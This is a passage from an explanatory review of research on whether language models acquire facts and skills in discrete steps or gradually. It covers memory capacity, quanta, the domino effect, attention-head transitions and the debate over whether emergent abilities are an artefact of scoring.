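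A rough argument explains the formula. Suppose the right answer to each question has a score of about 1. Crosstalk from the other facts gives each wrong answer a random score with a standard deviation of about √p/d. The highest of p such scores is about √(2 log p) standard deviations above zero. The right answer scores higher as long as √(2p log p)/d is less than 1, which gives the limit.

At d = 1,000, the memory has a million weights and can hold about 46,500 facts. Picking one answer out of 46,500 takes 15.5 bits, so the memory stores about 0.72 bits per weight. Memories of realistic size hold somewhat more facts than the formula predicts, because the limit is exact only for extremely large d. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture but have not proved would raise the capacity at d = 1,000 to about 67,000 facts.

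A memory past the limit can no longer recall every fact, but it doesn't lose them all. By the same rough argument, a memory given 93,000 facts could still recall about 44,000 if it dropped the rest. Below the limit, the right answers in the memories trained by Giorlandino and colleagues scored just above their strongest rivals. Past the limit, the scores spread out more, and a wrong answer scored higher for a sizeable fraction of facts. Each fact is still either recalled or not, but the score that determines this varies continuously.

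A memory can also keep a little of every fact instead of dropping some. Barnfield and colleagues studied a looser goal, where the right answer need only be near the top of the ranking. By their formulas, a memory with d = 1,000 could hold 280,000 facts, about six times the strict limit, and rank the right answer in roughly the top 5 per cent for nearly all of them. Most facts would have almost the same rank. This is close to what the graded view predicts.

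Whether an overfull memory drops facts or blurs them therefore depends on what its training rewards. The usual training loss for language models is closer to the strict goal, since it depends heavily on the strongest wrong answers. But a middle layer may only need to narrow down the candidates for later layers, so the looser goal could be more relevant there.

These results assume that all facts are equally important. When some facts are more common than others, *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that storing the most common ones gives nearly the lowest possible error for a given memory size. This agrees with the knapsack account and with the order in which quanta appear in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

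### Smooth laws of factual recall

Recall in ordinary language models looks much more gradual. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public databases. The final score, from 0 to 1, also depended on whether the reference was relevant to the topic.

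The main analysis covered 3,661 references from 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average score for each model and topic followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The predicted recall score rises gradually with model size, with no sudden jump. For a topic with 1.2 million works, the score is 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.58 for one with 70 billion and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 32 works, the scores for the same three sizes are 0.04, 0.15 and 0.35.

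The formula explains about 60 per cent of the variation between the 384 combinations of model and topic, with model size alone accounting for 42 points and topic frequency adding 18. The number of published works is only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in a model's training data, because new papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. That may be why, in the formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as having more than a thousand times as many papers on a topic. Models of the same size but with different training also differed by up to 0.23 in quality.

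One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references and so has a financial interest in the results. In a comparison with 301 human ratings, the service never accepted a fabricated reference as real, but it failed to confirm some real ones.

### What an average can hide

Even if a model learns each fact abruptly, the average across facts can rise smoothly, as it does for concepts in the toy model. Smith and colleagues assume a threshold for each fact in the theory behind their formula. A model recalls a fact when its signal, which grows with the fact's frequency, is stronger than the crosstalk from other facts, which shrinks as the model grows. Because facts differ widely in frequency, they cross this threshold at different model sizes, and the proportion recalled rises smoothly. The researchers chose the S-shaped curve because it is convenient and stays between 0 and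 1, so its good fit is not evidence for the assumed threshold.

Differences in frequency therefore help reconcile the results for Gu and colleagues' biographies with those for these references. The biographies were equally common, so their thresholds coincided and the average rose abruptly, whereas any thresholds for the references were spread out because their frequencies varied widely.

The threshold account predicts that larger models should recall more obscure papers. Among real references, the median citation count was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The trend held across ten models from four families. However, a graded account also predicts this trend, since recall of obscure papers would still improve as models grow.

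Many references were partly correct, which seems to favour the graded view. In political science, eight of the nine references from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Among larger models, 28 per cent of references were partly verified at 8 billion parameters, 19 per cent at 70 billion and 15 per cent at 405 billion.

But a reference contains several facts. The model that kept naming *Polyarchy* had evidently stored the author and title, but not reliably the year. A partly correct reference could therefore combine fully stored facts with missing ones. When Smith and colleagues scored only whether the title matched a real paper, the formula fitted about as well and recall rose more steeply with model size. This result still averages over many titles, so it cannot show whether each title is stored fully or not at all.

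To settle this, researchers would have to follow the same individual facts through a series of models, because averages by topic don't show what happens to each fact. They would need facts of known frequency, many wordings of each question, and the probability the model gives the right answer, not just whether it answered correctly. If facts are all-or-nothing, most of these probabilities should be near chance or near certainty, and each fact should move from one to the other within a narrow range of model sizes. If knowledge is graded, many facts should have intermediate probabilities that rise slowly from one model to the next. The survey of Arabic Wikipedia by Aijaz and colleagues fits the first pattern somewhat better, since few facts were in the middle tier and many of those changed tier on a second test. But it measured how often models of a few fixed sizes answered correctly, and a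 model may fail to recall a fact that its weights contain.

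## How skills are acquired in steps during training

Language models also learn procedures, such as continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In this section, a skill is "all-or-nothing" if a network acquires it in one step instead of improving at it throughout training. The best evidence from language models suggests that such steps happen because some skills are hard to find through training, though they could also come from the shortage of room that makes narrow networks drop features.

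### Learning in order of use

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, even though particular abilities appear suddenly. They propose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that some quanta are used in more predictions than others. In their model, a well-trained network learns the most used quanta first, and a larger network learns more of them in the same order. They also assume that how often quanta are used follows a power law, with a few used very often and many used rarely.

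In the simplest version, every prediction depends on exactly one quantum. The fraction of predictions that need the k-th quantum is

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The number α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose the average loss on a prediction is b if the model lacks the quantum it needs and a if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

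Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

For large n, the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all the missing quanta is close to the area under that curve from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/α. This gives

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss above its minimum therefore falls as n^(−α), a smooth power law, even though the network learns each quantum in one step.

If α is 1, for example, about 61 per cent of predictions need the most common quantum, 15 per cent need the next and 0.6 per cent need the tenth. A model with 10 quanta lacks the right one for 5.8 per cent of predictions, and a model with 100 lacks it for 0.6 per cent. When a model learns the hundredth quantum, the loss on the predictions that need it drops from b to a in one step. But those predictions are only 0.006 per cent of the total, so the remaining excess loss falls by 1 per cent, too little to notice on a graph.

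If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number learned is proportional to model size, and the loss falls with size at the same rate α. Michaud and colleagues measured a rate of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that rate, a model with ten times as many quanta would still have 83 per cent of the excess loss, and halving that loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

### Tests on parity problems and text

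The artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues used has this structure by design. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network has to compute the *parity* of a particular set of three bits, meaning whether the set contains an odd or an even number of ones. Wider networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and networks below an approximate width for each subtask did not learn it. The order was less regular when the researchers varied width than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

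To look for quanta in language, researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped tokens for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways, assuming that the model used the same skill to predict every token in a group. In one group, each token continued a numerical sequence. Group size should be proportional to rank raised to the power of about −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24. This is weak support, because the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and the method assumes that each token needs only one quantum.

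"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that everything a model learns is discrete, and describes this as probably its riskiest assumption. It also questions whether these discrete units, called quanta, are independent, since some may depend on others. Later researchers have revised the paper's account of when quanta are learned and in what order.

### The domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on the rare task began just after the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the *domino effect*.

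They trace it to the *optimizer*, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. Popular optimizers such as Adam rescale these changes, so a weak signal may move a weight about as far as a strong one. In the extreme case, only the sign of the signal matters, and the common task determines the direction in which nearly every weight moves until the network has learned that task. Its signal then disappears, and the rare task sets the direction and is learned at full speed. In a simplified model, using only the sign at most doubled the rare task's learning time, plain gradient descent delayed the task in inverse proportion to its frequency, and Adam was in between.

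They describe the competition with an equation in which uᵢ is the fraction of skill i that the network has not yet learned:

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

Here η sets the overall speed of learning, and N₀ stands for effort lost to noise. Each skill receives a share of the learning in proportion to its frequency and to how much of it remains unlearned. Dividing the equation for one skill by the equation for another gives

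u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁)

If skill 1 is ten times as common as skill 2, the network has learned only 21 per cent of skill 2 by the time it has learned 90 per cent of skill 1. If skill 1 is only 10 per cent more common, the network has learned 88 per cent of skill 2 by that point. Skills of similar frequency should therefore improve together. In the simulations, the network clearly learned skills one after another only when frequencies fell steeply from each skill to the next, and only for the first few skills. Predicting ordinary text presumably requires many skills of similar frequency, so a strict sequence seems unlikely in that case.

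The domino effect also changes the predicted rate of progress. Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time needed to learn the n-th skill is proportional to n^(α+1), whereas in a strict domino sequence it is proportional to n. If α is 0.4, the hundredth skill takes 25 times as long to reach as the tenth under the original theory, and 10 times as long under the domino theory. When *Physics of Skill Learning* repeated the experiment with 500 parity subtasks, the measured rates for the best optimizer settings fell between the two predictions.

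The optimizer may affect whether skills are all-or-nothing. In a simulation with 40 skills competing for 10 dimensions, an optimizer called Lion tended to learn each skill either fully or not at all, and which ones it learned was partly random. Adam, another optimizer, left more skills partly learned. The model was highly simplified, but the result suggests that two networks of the same size, trained on the same data with different optimizers, could differ in how many skills they learn only partly.

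### Skills that depend on other skills

A network may also learn skills in sequence because it needs one to learn another. *Physics of Skill Learning* tested this with three equally common tasks: finding the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and of all four together. The network began to learn the four-bit task just after it had mastered both pairs. When the researchers replaced that task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the replacement much later. Most likely, the network had used its answers for the pairs to solve the original task.

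*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar dependencies in open language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model was tested at about 20 points in training on 91 tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned once accuracy reached 80 per cent. The models learned copying first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning late. They came from four families trained on different data, but learned the tasks in similar orders. The average rank correlation across 45 pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

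In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. The scoring method explains some of this order. A model that gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets both right 72 per cent of the time. It would pass the threshold on each component but not on the combined task, even if it had learned everything gradually. The shared order also became much weaker when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fixed fraction of each model's own best score.

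Their results on internal activations are better evidence that combining skills takes additional learning. They predicted the learning curve of each combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activations, with an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the error grew by 13.5 points on average. The curves of combined tasks evidently share something that the curves of simple tasks lack.

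Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, include both frequency and dependency in one rule. The time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to

κ / p

where p is the fraction of examples that need it and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. Computing x⁸ directly is hard, for example, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times.

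They tested the theory on networks learning parity problems. With 64 separate tasks, the loss on each task dropped sharply, but at a different time. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the typical drop on a single task. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with a parity that several tasks shared, and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. The loss on one task fell to half a bit, paused there and later dropped to zero. Half a bit is exactly the loss that remains if the network knows only the task's own parity. When that parity is 0, the answer must be 1, and when it is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, which the network can only guess. An intermediate score can therefore come from one skill that the network has fully learned and another that it lacks completely.

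The order of learning depended on how common each kind of question was in training. When questions about a combined task were 1.1 times as common as questions about its component, the networks learned the component first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently without relying on the components. A component that one model needs for a skill may therefore be unnecessary in a model trained on a different mix of data.

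Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to write numbers such as 346 in words. They extracted 13 candidate quanta from the record of its training and used them to build a simpler model, which chose the same next word as the original 84.7 per cent of the time. The quanta had step-like learning curves, although the method did not require them to. But naming numbers follows a short, known set of rules, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on ordinary text. They also note that complex skills might develop gradually.

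### Steps hidden in the average loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for steps without choosing the skills in advance. They tracked the loss on each example separately, then divided every change in that loss among directions in the space of weights. A direction's contribution is roughly the slope of the example's loss along it, multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. Examples whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction are grouped together, because they probably depend on the same skill. One example can belong to several groups, so the method can handle tokens that draw on many quanta.

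They tried it on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their total loss curves, the groups corresponded only to the position of the digit in the answer. When they used the separate directions instead, they also found groups of examples that require carrying a digit. The method also found interpretable groups in English text.

This shows that a loss curve can hide separate skills, but it is less clear evidence that those skills arrive suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement speeds up most. Even a gradual curve has such a moment, so finding one does not show that a skill arrived suddenly.

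### Attention patterns and sudden abilities

The strongest evidence for sudden learning in language models concerns *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Together, the weights form the head's *attention pattern*.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, and each run had up to 154 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), most of them 1,000 steps apart. The four tasks were repeating a string of numbers, finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying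 the recipient in a sentence about John giving something to Mary. They counted an ability as having emerged once the model's top choice was the right next token.

All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the string task, while some of the smaller models never did. This is consistent with the split between runs that Zhao and colleagues found. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed close to zero and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability can take any value between 0 and 1, the jump can't be explained by scoring answers as only right or wrong.

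The attention patterns changed at the same moment. Before the jump, two of the heads involved in the string task spread their attention almost evenly across tokens. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token the model had to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it, without changing any weights. They tried each head separately, selected the 16 that most increased the probability of the right answer, and inserted the patterns of those 16 together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already do most of the rest of the computation, but its heads drew on the wrong tokens.

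The heads were chosen by their effect on the same example, so the test may overstate how much they matter in general. It also brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, which does not show that the ability could have appeared much earlier. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so the average score over many examples would improve more gradually. For the string task, however, the important heads for different examples overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen heads would.

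A skill can also depend mostly on one attention head. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on algebra problems in which the symbols changed meaning from one problem set to the next. A single head did most of the copying of earlier answers. On problems that the model could not solve by copying, accuracy stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly.

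### Difficulty of learning and lack of room

Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on problems where they knew the right attention pattern, to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one problem, the model read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. The loss fell in jumps as the model learned which inputs determined each output, one output after another, in an order that depended on the random seed. When the researchers biased the attention weights towards the correct inputs, the same model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

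The delay probably came from the difficulty of finding the pattern, not from a lack of capacity. The network had roughly 200,000 weights, and a table of 256 yes-or-no entries is enough to specify which inputs matter for every output. With 8 input bits, models learned every pattern they were given, but with 32 they learned almost none within 10,000 steps, except those in which each output depended on one input or on all of them. One likely reason is that the number of possible input combinations grows quickly. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, but about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

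In another problem, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The pattern is simple, but longer rows made it much harder to find. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. The initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps with biased attention, whatever the length of the row.

More heads helped on both problems, possibly because each head searches for the pattern separately. On the parity problem, dividing a layer of fixed width into 128 tiny heads still worked well. Larger language models usually have more heads, which may partly explain why they acquire these abilities earlier.

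The theory of limited capacity describes a different kind of absence. In a narrow toy model at its lowest possible error, adding a dropped feature would increase the total error, so further training should not restore it. A transformer that has not found a useful attention pattern would have lower error if it did, and might find it with longer training or a different random seed. So a safety tester who finds that a model lacks a dangerous skill can't assume that the model is too small to learn it.

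The evidence from language models covers only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In the artificial problems, the right pattern depended on the tokens' positions, not their content, so patterns that depend on meaning may behave differently.

### Jumps between arrangements in the toy model

The toy model can also learn a feature late in training even when it has room for it. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied the model with two dimensions and exactly one feature active at a time. During training, the error often stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly as the representation vectors moved into a new arrangement.

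They proved that several regular polygons are *critical points*, where the slope of the average error is zero in every direction. Training follows this slope, so it slows down near these points. With six features, five vectors can form a pentagon while the sixth feature has no vector. The average error is then 0.069, about four-fifths of which comes from the missing feature. If all six features have vectors and these form a hexagon, the error is 0.048. The extra crosstalk roughly triples the error on each of the original five features, but this increase is smaller than the error removed by representing the sixth.

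The ReLU helps explain why the sixth vector need not grow steadily from zero. In the pentagon, the missing feature can have a negative bias, so the ReLU keeps its output at zero even if the feature gets a very short vector. If the bias is −0.2, for example, the vector's squared length has to exceed 0.2 before the output responds to the feature. Until then, lengthening the vector does not reduce the error.

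Chen and colleagues relate the order of the arrangements to their complexity, which they measure with a number λ. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon requires three more weights to have particular values. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights against the data, approximately favours the arrangement with the smallest value of

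nL + λ log n

where L is the average error and n is the number of training examples. With little data, the simpler pentagon can win despite its larger error. As n grows, nL outgrows λ log n and the learner switches to the hexagon. The researchers conjecture that a similar tradeoff underlies the jumps in ordinary training. In support of this, they found that sudden drops in error coincided with rises in estimated complexity.

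A feature that has no vector partway through training may therefore gain one later, even if the network's width stays the same. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, longer training did not bring back the missing features.

### Features that change after accuracy levels off

The features behind a skill can keep changing long after the skill has appeared. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) examined how three open models with about a billion parameters learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained *crosscoders*, sparse autoencoders that cover several checkpoints with a single dictionary, and then estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at each checkpoint.

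In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed about the same up to 286 billion tokens, but the important features continued to change. Early features often detected particular words or fragments, such as the ending "-ans", while later ones detected broader grammatical classes, such as plural nouns for people, prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a model trained on many languages, features shared between languages replaced some that had served a single language.

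The table shows how three features in Pythia-1B divided their total effect among the checkpoints.

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The effect of the first row's feature seems to decline gradually, while the other two features had almost no effect at one checkpoint and a large effect at a later one. Three checkpoints are too few to tell whether such a change was sudden, especially as 282 billion tokens of training separate the last two. The percentages also measure how much a feature mattered for one task, not the length of its vector. A feature could affect verb agreement less because the model had come to rely on other features, even if the model still represented it as clearly as before.

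## Whether discrete learning explains sudden gains between model sizes

Researchers first noticed sudden abilities by comparing finished models of different sizes, rather than checkpoints of one model. Small and medium models scored at chance on a test, while the largest did well. Discrete learning could produce this jump, but so could gradual learning combined with a strict scoring rule. "All-or-nothing" can describe a single concept or skill that a model either has or lacks, or a whole training run that ends with or without an ability.

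### A minimum size for each ability

Under the standard definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored near zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

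One explanation is that each ability needs a minimum amount of capacity. A problem with many sequential steps may need a model with many layers, and a test of general knowledge may need enough parameters to store it. On this view, small models fail for much the same reason that narrow toy models drop features.

The Word in Context test, which covers the meanings of words in sentences, seems to fit this explanation. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected a flaw in the architecture or the training objective. PaLM, a later Google model without the changes they had suggested, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters.

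But a capability does not always appear at the same number of parameters. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that PaLM may have done better because it had better training data and a better way of splitting numbers into digits. If so, the two larger models may well have had enough capacity for these tasks.

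### Gradual learning with strict scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, propose that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability of the right token then rises smoothly too, for example as

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, the accuracy is about p^L, assuming that errors are independent. For long answers, this stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply.

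*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites published accuracies for adding three-digit numbers of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the model is equally good at all of them, these figures correspond to 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit. For each tenfold increase in size, accuracy per digit rose no faster between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters than between 6 billion and 13 billion.

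Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance jumped when they required the whole answer to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens. They also generated more test questions, because a small test can't distinguish a very low success rate from zero. With the larger tests, even the smallest model did better than chance.

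They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules: whether the answer matched the target exactly, and whether the model gave the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which depends on the probability given to the right option, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image classifiers that were improving smoothly, by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

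Berti and colleagues find this less convincing. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, counting wrong tokens treats an error of 7,000 as a single slip. They also point out that the results from larger tests look smooth partly because the graph has a logarithmic scale. On some of the problems, accuracy still rose from below 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent at the largest size. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so we can't tell from these four models how sudden the rise was.

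Strict scoring explains sudden gains on multiple-choice tests less easily than sudden gains in arithmetic. A model's answer changes from wrong to right when the correct option scores higher than every other option. This should happen at different model sizes for questions of different difficulty, but the average score jumps only if it happens for many questions at about the same size.

Some jumps remain under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Du and colleagues with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and some other tests stayed near chance until a model's overall training loss fell below a certain value, which was similar for all three sizes, and then improved. The pattern persisted on MMLU under the Brier score. The transitions that Gu and colleagues found for stored facts also appeared in the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only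 that some reported abilities are artefacts, and do not rule out real emergence.

### A task with five parts

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether a model learns in discrete steps. Suppose a task has five parts, a model gets each part right independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if all five are right. The success rate is then p⁵.

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all five right |
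|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 97% | 86% |

A model could get half of the parts right by giving the right token a probability of one half on every part. It could also do so by having learned half of the relevant concepts perfectly and the rest not at all. If each question draws on five concepts at random and the model must get all five parts right, it will answer about 3 per cent of the questions in either case. As models grow and p, the share of parts they get right, rises, both kinds of learning produce the same accuracy curve.

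Partial credit does not separate the two models either, since both get half of the parts right. The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found are therefore compatible with discrete learning. They acknowledge this possibility when they discuss quanta, noting that a task that needs several becomes possible only once a model has them all.

The same 3 per cent could also come from differences between training runs. If every question depends on one shared ability, and 3 per cent of runs acquire it, the average over many runs is 3 per cent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to examine individual questions and repeated runs.

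| What is learned | One question, with many sampled answers | Many questions, one model | Many runs of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part, gradually | Right about 3% of the time | Similar odds on each question | Similar scores |
| Separate concepts, each fully or not at all | Nearly always right or nearly always wrong | About 3% of questions reliably right | Similar scores, perhaps on different questions |
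| One shared ability, fully or not at all | Nearly always right or nearly always wrong | Nearly all right or nearly all wrong | About 3% of runs succeed |

These are idealised cases. A model can guess a missing part correctly, and a model that learns gradually can also get some questions right almost always and others almost never if their difficulty varies enough. Evidence for discrete concepts would be stronger if the questions a model failed were the ones that required a concept it lacked. For example, a model that has not learned the concept of carrying a digit should fail on all sums that require it, and a slightly larger model that has learned it should succeed on nearly all of them.

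Discrete learning alone does not make a test score jump, since models may learn different concepts at different sizes. In the example above, the score rises steeply because all five parts are required. A much steeper jump would occur only if most questions depended on the same missing piece, or if models learned many pieces at about the same size, as they did with the equally common biographies.

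Opposing trends can also hide gradual changes. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. It climbed quickly once performance on easy questions began to recover.

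*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues, in Berti and colleagues' summary, that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to identify an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without referring to every weight. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues inserted into earlier checkpoints are evidence of this kind, but for changes during training rather than between model sizes.

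### Two hundred runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues tested the third possibility with 200 runs of their addition task at each network size. The networks learned from sums of numbers with up to 35 digits, written in reverse order with hints marking each digit's position, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. One series varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in networks with six layers. Another varied the number of layers from 1 to 12, with eight heads per layer.

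None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. At three layers, or at two heads per layer, the scores abruptly split into a low cluster and a high one. This supports the idea of a minimum capacity. A related task, counting from one number to another, gives even clearer evidence. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly over the lengths they had trained on, but none could count over sequences twice as long, however wide the layer was.

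The minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. As the addition networks grew beyond the minimum, the proportion of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. Someone who trained one network at each size would probably get scores close to the most common ones, and might mistake the size at which scores jumped for the minimum.

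Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, even though the chance of success rises steadily. There is a further 41 per cent chance that at least one success is followed by a failure at a larger size. Using the same seed at every size does not prevent this, because one seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. On the counting task, one seed gave a sharp jump and another gave an almost straight line, with the same data and training settings.

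Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the clusters came from requiring the whole answer to be right. For each sum, they took the loss on the token that the network predicted worst, then averaged over all the sums. The two clusters remained under this continuous measure. But one badly predicted token still determines the score for a whole sum, so the check does not fully answer the objection about strict scoring. Their experiments on language models used a more ordinary measure.

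### Partly reset language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated separate runs. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output head in the open model Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, then trained the whole model further. They did this 80 times for each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions.

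MMLU questions have four options, so a model would score 25 per cent by guessing. When these questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25 per cent or above. When the share was above 20 per cent, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or better.

The clusters also appeared in the loss on the right answers. At 10 per cent MMLU data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). At 5 per cent, nearly all the weak runs had zero accuracy, but their losses still fell into separate groups. The loss on the training data had a single smooth peak, so the clusters were not simply a result of some runs training badly overall.

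These clusters mainly reflect the answer format. A model can score well below 25 per cent only if it often fails to choose any of the four options, and the runs in the upper cluster had learned to choose one. Some scored above 25 per cent, which suggests they had also recovered some knowledge, but none of the results show that knowledge itself comes in two clusters. Measuring the loss doesn't remove this problem, because a model that hasn't learned the format also gives a low probability to the right letter. The same concern applies to the MMLU results of Du and colleagues.

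The test's format is an example of a shared missing piece, because every question depends on it. A model that learns the format improves on the whole test at once. Its knowledge of history or law may have been there all along, or may have grown gradually.

All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained model, with only its last attention layer and output head reset, so they may differ less than models trained separately from scratch, or differ in other ways. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters did not fall into the lower cluster at 10 per cent MMLU data, but it also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so this comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

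### Runs that learn different rules

In a failed run, the model may have learned something different rather than nothing. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour either one.

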